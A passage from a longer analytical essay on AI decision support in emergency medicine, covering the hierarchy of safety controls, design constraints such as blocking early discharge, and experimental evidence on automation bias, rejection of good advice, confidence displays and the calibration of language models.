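Safety engineers rank remedies in a *hierarchy of controls*. The best remedy removes the hazard, the next best puts a guard between the hazard and people, and the last resort is to warn or train them. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, explains that engineering controls such as machine guards protect people without necessarily changing their behaviour. For example, a guard over a saw blade protects an operator who hasn't read the warning label.

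The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, adopts this ranking. Manufacturers must, "in the order given", eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, add protection against the remaining risks, and inform users about what the protection doesn't cover. They must also ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation don't lead to hazardous situations, and they should avoid giving operators monitoring work "that requires lengthy concentration".

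The regulation sometimes treats an operator with a clear view as equal to an automatic lock, though. Before machinery starts, either the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the controls must prevent starting while someone is there. The manufacturer may rely on a warning signal only if neither is possible.

The law closest to the chest-pain adviser is probably the one on medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). It sets out the same three steps "in the following order of priority", with warnings and training last. The AI Act also lists these steps, in *Article 9* (European Commission), but without that phrase. It partly keeps the order, because its second step covers only risks "that cannot be eliminated". Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical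 information, so it seems largely to exclude the risk created when a hospital gives one doctor too many patients. Like Article 14, Article 9 does not yet apply to high-risk systems.

In the emergency department, removing the hazard could mean scheduling every discharge decision for after the second test, so that nobody has to decide with only the first result. The guard would be software that blocks an early discharge. The display's "10%, second test missing" is only a warning, and on this view, stating the uncertainty accurately doesn't make it a stronger safeguard. The distinction can also matter in a product-liability claim if the designer relied on a warning where a guard was feasible.

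Hospitals have their own version of the ranking. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* ranks actions by strength, using a table that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. "Stronger" actions include fittings that make it physically impossible to connect a tube to the wrong device. "Weaker" ones include training and new policies, which the guide describes as unlikely to bring lasting improvement by themselves.

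The table ranks actions by how little they rely on people remembering to do a task correctly. The doctor read the warning and misjudged it, which isn't quite the same problem as forgetting. If anything, this strengthens the case for a guard, because a block on the discharge order works whether the doctor is tired, distracted or wrong about what 10% means.

The rank of warnings is less settled than the slogan suggests. The medical-device regulation counts alarms as protection, one step above warnings. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, a one-page version of the hospital table, rates computer alerts about drug interactions as "intermediate" but audible alarms and caution labels as "weaker". A message that interrupts the doctor as he enters the discharge order might therefore rank above a percentage in the corner of his screen. A high rank also does not prove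 that a measure works in a hospital. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) classifies the safety measures that clinical teams proposed in four English hospitals and refers to the ranking's "supposed effectiveness".

### Five kinds of constraint

Designers and hospitals can build in limits at several points, and each would have changed something different for the doctor.

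| Constraint | What the doctor would have met |
|---|---|
| Withhold the advice while evidence is missing | No percentage, only a note that the second test is outstanding |
| Narrow the options | A menu offering "stay overnight" and "wait for the test", but not "discharge" |
| Block the action | A discharge order that the software refuses until the result arrives |
| Require a second signature or a delay | A request for a colleague's approval, or a fixed wait |
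| Restrict what the system may do | An adviser that cannot issue or carry out orders |

Withholding the advice would have removed the number that reassured the doctor, but he could still have sent the man home on his own judgment. Some early estimates are also urgent. If the system gives a 60% chance of a heart attack after the first test, a doctor needs to know at once. The designer could show high estimates and withhold low ones, but doctors would soon learn that a blank screen means a lower risk, and they might find that reassuring too.

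Blocking the action is the surest of the five, but the case for it is much stronger when it forces a short wait than when it forces an admission. Suppose that some of the blocked patients really do have a 10% risk, while the rest have none, as their doctors can tell from information the system lacks. With a perfect second test, waiting saves 1.9 nights for each patient in the first group (a loss of 0.1 instead of 2.0) and adds a loss of 0.1 for each in the second. The block then does more good than harm if more than 1 in 20 of the blocked patients belong to the first group. With the imperfect test described earlier, the figure is about 1 in 12. If the only alternative to discharge were a night in hospital, nearly half would have to belong to the first group.

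Leaving an option off the menu has much the same effect as blocking it, but the doctor may not notice. He can object to a block because he sees that the software has refused something, whereas an option that isn't listed may never occur to him or the patient. Either constraint should stop only the doctor's order, and a patient who understands the risk should still be free to leave.

The hospital table ranks a second signature near the bottom. When one person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation, the table lists this as a double check, rated "weaker". Independent calculations by two nurses are rated "intermediate". If each of two doctors would approve one in five bad discharges, and they judge independently, both approve only one in 25. If the second follows the first, both approve one in five. The second doctor should therefore record her own view before seeing her colleague's.

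A delay helps if new evidence arrives during it. A two-hour delay would give the doctor the blood test result, while a ten-minute delay would only allow time to reconsider the same 10%.

Restricting the system's powers would not have helped, because this adviser could not discharge anyone. Such limits are meant for AI agents, which take actions themselves. In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg lists tight permissions, reversible actions, rate limits and mandatory review delays among the ways to control them. He also argues that agents should assist and never make decisions that directly affect the business. The chest-pain patient went home even though the adviser already met that condition.

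### Unforeseen cases and unseen rule-makers

Rules fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the hospital's software records a transfer to a specialist heart unit as a discharge. A patient with a 60% estimate needs to go immediately, but the block holds him until the second test because its author was thinking of patients who go home. Bainbridge makes the same complaint about written procedures. They can't cover every possibility, so managers who train operators to follow instructions also rely on them to fill the gaps intelligently.

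She also suggests a partial answer, which is to check the effects of people's actions except where they must follow a set sequence. Such a check assumes nothing about how people produce those effects. A rule that no patient may leave medical care with the test outstanding would allow the transfer, but it would still fail if the laboratory's equipment broke down. The hospital could let a senior doctor lift the block, but would then be relying on a second signature again. Supporters can more plausibly accept that some blocks will be mistaken and use them only where a mistake does little harm, as is usually true of a two-hour wait. How often hospitals can find such places is a question for trials of hard stops.

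Another objection is that a constraint is also a human decision, made earlier by someone less visible. Bainbridge's first irony is that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. The 5% cut-off also involves a value judgment, because it is right only if a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as a needless night in hospital. If the hospital raised the cut-off to 10% to free beds, the ratio would fall to nine, and the doctors might never know. A bad cut-off affects every patient it applies to, rather than one at a time as a doctor's misjudgment does.

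Supporters reply that, unlike the doctor, the people who set the cut-off can take weeks over it, study thousands of past cases, ask patients what they value, and correct an error once for everybody. This argument is convincing only if somebody checks their work. Green's procedure would help, because the hospital would have to publish the 5% figure and the reasons for it before the software blocked anyone.

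Bainbridge's argument also applies to the block itself, since it is automated too. Doctors who know that the software stops dangerous discharges may check less carefully and assume that a patient is safe if no block appears. They would then miss a patient whom the system puts at 4% but who looks grey and is sweating. Bainbridge also asks who will notice when an alarm system isn't working, and the same question applies to a block that doesn't trigger. The Machinery Regulation requires that users be able to test safety functions where applicable. A hospital could similarly test the block by regularly entering fictitious patients whose discharge the software should stop. These tests would detect a broken block, but they wouldn't make doctors check more carefully.

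Bloomberg doubts that businesses will keep their constraints. They adopt agents to gain speed and cut staff, but limits slow the agents down and need staff to run them. He expects "the business will win and governance will suffer". A crowded emergency department faces similar pressure. The Machinery Regulation forbids changes to a control system's settings that could lead to hazardous situations, but a hospital can't freeze its cut-off, because new data may require a correction. It could allow changes only after publishing the reasons, so that anyone who raised the 5% to clear beds would have to disclose that.

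## How often people accept wrong advice

Human review can prevent harm only if reviewers can tell good advice from bad, and supporters of review and of built-in limits disagree about how well reviewers can do this. Across many experiments, headline figures for the damage done by wrong advice range from under 1% to about 80%, mostly because researchers counted different things and the advice was wrong more often in some experiments than in others.

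### Two figures that seem to conflict

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, though the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the journal's publisher, RSNA.

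| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares one set of images with another, not the same images with and without advice. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading. Some of the radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 images without the advice, and some may have chosen a wrong category other than the suggested one. But the 60-point gap among the inexperienced readers seems too large for these errors to explain.

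The second figure comes from *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Two junior and two senior radiologists read written reports of neck-artery scans and sorted the arteries into six classes by the fatty deposits described. They worked alone first and later with suggestions from a language model. An answer counted as right if it matched what experts had concluded from the same reports. Across 800 classifications, the two juniors were right 61.75% of the time alone and 87.75% with DeepSeek-R1, the larger of the two models tested. But 33 of the 800 classifications, or 4.1%, were right without AI and wrong with it.

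Dratsch and colleagues' low scores cover only cases with wrong advice, whereas the 4.1% covers every case, including the many in which the model was right or the doctor was already wrong. On the full set of 866 arteries, DeepSeek-R1 alone was wrong about one time in eight. At that rate, the juniors received wrong advice on about 100 of their 800 classifications. If they would have got 62% of those right alone, wrong advice could have changed about 62 right answers to wrong ones, and the 33 that changed are about half that number. This estimate is rough because the arteries the model gets wrong are probably harder for junior doctors too, which would make the true share higher, and some answers may have changed for unrelated reasons, which would make it lower. Still, half is much closer to the mammogram result than 4.1% is.

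How often the advice is wrong also matters. In the mammogram test it was wrong 30% of the time, which lowered the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy by about 18 points compared with advice that was always right. If they had reacted the same way to advice that was wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy would have fallen by 3 points.

### What the researchers count

Researchers usually measure automation bias by counting *negative consultations*, in which someone starts with a right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. This requires a record of the answer given before the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded these first answers for 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a language-model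 system that cites its sources, and could revise their own. The published counts are enough to work out what happened to all 736 decisions.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

In 17 decisions, doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. These were 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which a doctor who was initially right received wrong advice. A hospital estimating how many extra errors the system causes would use the 2.3%, while the 35% is more useful for judging whether doctors can resist bad advice.

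CORA gave 92 wrong answers, and the doctors' final answers were also wrong in 61 of those cases, so as a safety barrier the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors. In 44 of the 61, the doctor had been wrong from the start. Automation bias didn't cause those errors, but they would affect a patient in the same way.

Another six answers changed from right to wrong even though CORA was right. A count of every change from right to wrong, like the carotid figure, therefore includes some that did not come from following bad advice.

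The lowest rates come from studies that divide by all assisted decisions, including those where the AI was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell in 32 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.6%). Only 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. In 477 readings (9.1%), a wrong diagnosis became right. These results are good evidence that the tool helped, but they show little about how the pathologists behaved when it was wrong.

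An adviser can bring estimates closer to the truth on average without improving the decisions that depend on them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. With the AI, the experts' average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds. But a form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. Wrong advice moved 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) to the wrong side, while right advice moved only 29 to the correct side, a difference that could easily be chance. The chest-pain doctor also has to act on a threshold, so more accurate estimates might not improve his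 decisions either.

Researchers can also give one group sound advice and another group faulty advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using and checking AI. Each doctor worked through six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The doctors with sound advice put the correct diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with partly faulty advice, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment. Since only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, the drop on those cases may have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors chose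 to consult ChatGPT, so many could have been misled by advice they had asked for. The training did not eliminate the harm, and the trial can't show whether it reduced it because there was no untrained group.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate from a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would otherwise be wrong 20% of the time would be wrong about 25% of the time. This effect is much smaller than the one in the mammogram result, but the estimate averages over very different tasks, including reading heart tracings and administering drugs.

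### Why people follow wrong advice

One explanation is that people look less carefully at what AI has already checked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. Unlike the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this study measured how readers performed without AI, but its sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

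People may also accept advice because it saves them effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had written them. They scored each worker on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

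The workers with the extra task rejected fewer suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias, which is reasonable but incomplete. These workers also rejected fewer *correct* suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. So the extra effort made people less willing to reject any suggestion, but it didn't make them worse at telling good suggestions from bad. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference either, though it was only £0.75.

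*Anchoring* is a third explanation. It means that a number someone has seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

*weight* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Anchoring can distort an estimate without changing the decision. Suppose the chest-pain doctor privately put the risk of a heart attack at 10% and a faulty system displayed 2%. With a weight of 0.5, the doctor would settle on 6%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold, and would keep the patient. He would send the patient home only if the weight was above 0.65.

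In the pathology experiment, a version of this measure averaged 0.51, and it rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when the experts had only ten seconds. Time pressure didn't make negative consultations more frequent (19 of 280 in both conditions), but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth, by 28 points instead of 19. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is generally sensible when the adviser is well-intentioned and independent, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less far.

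The last common explanation is excessive trust in machines, but the evidence for it is mixed. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of their workers a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors. Yet it made no difference whether the first three suggestions a worker saw were all correct or all wrong. The workers' trust seems to have come from their general opinion of AI rather than this system's performance. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. In that case, at least, the problem was deference to advice in general.

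Information about how well an adviser has been tested can also affect how much people trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answers. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

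Some people follow wrong advice because it looks well supported. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether CORA's citations backed its answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought the citations supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 if they didn't. The doctors weren't assigned to these groups at random, and those already inclined to agree with CORA may have read the citations generously. Still, the doctors who were misled seem to have misjudged the evidence rather than failed to think about it. They had already read the citations, so asking them to check the sources would not have helped much.

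### Errors that people can check

Whether people accept wrong advice seems to depend at least as much on how hard the error is to check as on how much they trust the system. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of typing errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to find. They couldn't spot these errors by comparing two numbers, though they presumably trusted the AI no more than they did with the other types.

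The chest-pain doctor can't check a 10% estimate against a single patient. If the patient turns out to be having a heart attack, that is as consistent with an estimate of 2% or 40% as it is with 10%. The doctor can check the inputs, such as the patient's age, and notice signs that the system left out. But someone has to follow hundreds of patients to find out whether the system is calibrated.

Experience helps people check advice, though how much depends on the task. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's advice was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a better result for experts. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clear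 when working alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear both with and without it. In the pathology experiment, too, more experienced experts gave the AI's estimate less weight. A hospital that wants its reviewers to catch errors should probably not give the job to its most junior doctors, who are the most likely to need the system's help.

### Rejecting good advice

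The chest-pain doctor's mistake was closer to rejecting good advice, which, judging by the experiments, is common too. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who started out wrong and then saw a right answer from CORA failed to correct themselves in 61 of 171 cases (36%), almost the same rate at which they gave in to wrong advice. But because CORA was usually right, doctors missed 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and lost only 17 by accepting bad advice.

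The doctors showed some ability to tell CORA's right advice from its wrong advice. They switched to the right answer in 64% of cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, and gave up a correct answer in 35% of cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. With CORA's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up right on 31 of the decisions CORA got wrong, and wrong on 67 of those it got right. They would have scored 94% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's. So the doctors had knowledge that CORA lacked, as supporters of human judgment claim, but they lost more by overruling CORA than they gained.

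In several trials, people with an AI adviser also did not clearly do better than the adviser alone. Sánchez describes one by Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 doctors complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for those with ordinary reference sources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers didn't measure why the doctors gained so little, and either distrust or poor prompting may explain it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials, on managing patients and on diagnosis. In both, AI improved doctors' results, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a stronger model leaves the doctor fewer errors to correct.

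In the carotid study, by contrast, the two senior radiologists seem to have improved on the advice of a model that was better than they were. They scored 77% alone and 92.25% with DeepSeek-R1, while the model alone scored about 87%. The comparison is loose, because the model's score covers all 866 arteries and the radiologists saw only 400 of them. Junior radiologists using the model scored 87.75%, almost the same as the model alone. This fits the idea that reviewers need independent skill to be useful, but two senior radiologists are too few to establish it. The child-welfare staff whom Green mentions also caught many of their tool's errors.

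Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. On the easier aircraft, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, while both groups apparently rejected right advice in about 45%. The 45% figure is probably much too high. Each member of the public saw five easier aircraft, with AI advice on about four in nine of them. For 702 people, that makes about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to Kahn and colleagues' total of 1,592. So their total appears to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start, and it would count them as rejecting right advice because they didn't change their answer.

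The difference between cadets and the public in how often they followed wrong advice seems more reliable. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences, the predicted rates of following it were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They suggest that military training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task (77% in practice against 52%) and took the survey three years after the public did.

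Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

### From experiments to hospitals

These experiments contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six invented cases and four of seven emissions tables. Researchers do this because studying an error that appears once in 400 cases would require an enormous trial. As a result, the experiments' overall accuracy figures don't apply to a clinic. Even the rates at which people accept wrong advice may not apply, because people who see many errors may become suspicious. Kahn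 and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If that holds in clinics, doctors using a very good system may catch a smaller share of its mistakes than the experiments suggest, though there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

The lack of consequences could instead make studies overstate how often people accept wrong advice. A radiologist who misreads a test image harms nobody, and an online worker who wants to finish quickly has little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that resembled their work, and the positive studies that did the same found much weaker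 effects. The collection is small, and the mammogram experiment shows that professionals can also be prone to automation bias. But results from online workers judging unfamiliar cases probably exaggerate how careless a doctor would be.

Large trials in real clinics are reassuring about the overall effect of AI advice. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had started to overlook cancers that the AI missed, more would have come to light between screening rounds, but these were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). We can't tell from the trial how often radiologists accepted a wrong suggestion, but the results suggest that any such errors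 were too few to cancel out the benefit.

Mammography may be an unusually favourable case because the AI can mark a spot on an image and the radiologist can check it in seconds. The chest-pain adviser gives a probability, which is harder to check. Most of the experiments above also didn't tell people how likely the advice was to be wrong. In one trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the 72 doctors saw accuracy ratings for ChatGPT's recommendations, and their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's.

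## Whether honest uncertainty leads to better decisions

The accuracy ratings in that trial seem to have helped the doctors. Designers who add such displays hope that people will follow advice when the system's stated confidence is high and check it when it is low. Several other experiments have found less benefit, though few of them tested honest uncertainty figures.

### What people do with a confidence display

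In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had degrees and had used such models before, but none worked in medicine. Before accepting or rejecting an answer, they could follow its links or search the web.

A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a red bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step, and the last group saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

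| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The shaded words made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, by about six points each. Since half of the answers were wrong, the gain and the loss cancelled out. People may have agreed more because a page with only a few red words looks mostly safe. The shading is also easy to misread, because it reflects the probability the model gave a word, and a model can give a false word a high probability. The differences in overall accuracy, including the low score for the whole-answer bar, could all be due to chance.

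People checked answers less when they saw the step-by-step diagram. They clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. They were less confident in their own answers too, so overconfidence doesn't explain the drop in checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Accuracy barely changed, so the skipped checks may not have helped much on questions this hard. But a display that discouraged the chest-pain doctor from waiting for the second blood test could harm patients, even if it made no difference in a quiz.

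This experiment tests displays of uncertainty better than it tests honesty. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is small and old, and it gave the percentages for whole answers and steps when asked to rate its own confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept its overconfident ratings because people encounter such ratings in practice. Half of the answers were wrong, so calibrated scores for whole answers would have averaged about 50%. Anyone who took an overconfident bar at face value would have done worse. The displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the differences in their results.

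A much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), measured people's opinions of chatbot answers. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", while others saw only sources or nothing extra. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Once the researchers revealed the correct answer, the type of indicator no longer affected how much people trusted the chatbot.

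The effect disappeared once people knew the right answer, but by then they had no use for a confidence label. The small size of the effect beforehand matters more, because doctors have to decide before they know the answer. Even that is little evidence about honest labels, because the researchers put high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so it was sensible to ignore the labels. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to make a decision.

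Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users may be more useful to designers. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A person who reads "85%" as "already checked" will check less than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error. Stating the chest-pain risk as a frequency could avoid some of this confusion.

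In a survey of 1,000 AI users by the same researchers, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers.

Other experiments suggest that people notice stated confidence but don't make better decisions with it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, hedged wording made people accept fewer of the AI's answers but didn't make people more accurate. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants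 were less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low, but an explanation of the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

People may underuse an AI's advice even when they are told how often it is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing the AI's answers, participants were right 49.8% of the time. They would have gained about 26 points by copying the AI, if it did as well on these questions as its record suggested. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. The doctors who were reluctant to accept CORA's correct answers had the same problem.

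Other evidence suggests that uncertainty information can help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which AI assistance with confidence scores improved medical diagnosis more than assistance without them. It also cites a 2024 study by Marusich and colleagues as evidence that uncertainty information can reduce over-reliance when designers implement it carefully.

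Research on clinicians is thin. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice, but only two tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, on heart attacks, clinicians read heart tracings with a computer's diagnosis. A certainty score improved their performance, but they did worse when the score was very high, which Jackson and colleagues think may reflect automation bias. In the other, which used chest X-rays, explanations of the AI's advice helped experts but not other doctors when the AI's certainty was low.

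The heart-tracing study is the closest to the chest-pain case, and it somewhat supports showing the confidence figure. It also suggests that a high figure can do harm, so it matters how often systems state high confidence without good reason.

### How well calibrated current systems are

Whether honest uncertainty leads to better decisions depends on the kind of system. A model built for one job, like CoDE-ACS, learns its probabilities from thousands of patients whose outcomes are known, and a hospital can check those probabilities by counting how often the predicted outcome occurs. A general language model will usually give a probability for anything it is asked about.

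Those figures still tend to be too high in medicine. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on four sets of medical questions. The model's average stated probability exceeded its accuracy on every set, by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points. On 1,373 examination questions, it gave its answers an average probability of 97.3% and was right 82.7% of the time. When it gave a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41.1% of the time, although fewer than a hundred answers fell in that range. The test was deliberately hard on overconfident models. In 277 of the questions, none of the ordinary options was correct, and 100 concerned an organ that doesn't exist.

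GPT-6 Sol gave 93% of its answers at least a 90% probability of being correct. A hospital that asked doctors to review only the answers below 90% would have missed 180 of the model's 237 errors.

A system can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a system that assigns a probability to each option on a list and writes no text. On Spanish specialty-training examinations, its probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly. On descriptions of difficult patients, its average probability was 66%, but it was right half the time. Answers with a probability of at least 90% were right 98.5% of the time in the examinations and 84.6% of the time for the patients. A hospital that relied on the examination results would expect one or two errors in every 100 of these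 high-confidence answers and get about 15.

On one small test outside medicine, the best models did about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. The score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it doesn't isolate honesty. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

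The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. It estimated an average 61.7% chance of success on the 87 problems in the main analysis and solved nine (10.3%). The method exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a model that picks the problems it rates as most solvable will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

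Even so, its figures were informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used them to decide where to start. Likewise, a score that only ranked emergency patients could help staff decide whom to see first. But the chest-pain doctor needs an accurate number, because the decision depends on whether the man's risk is above or below 4.8%.

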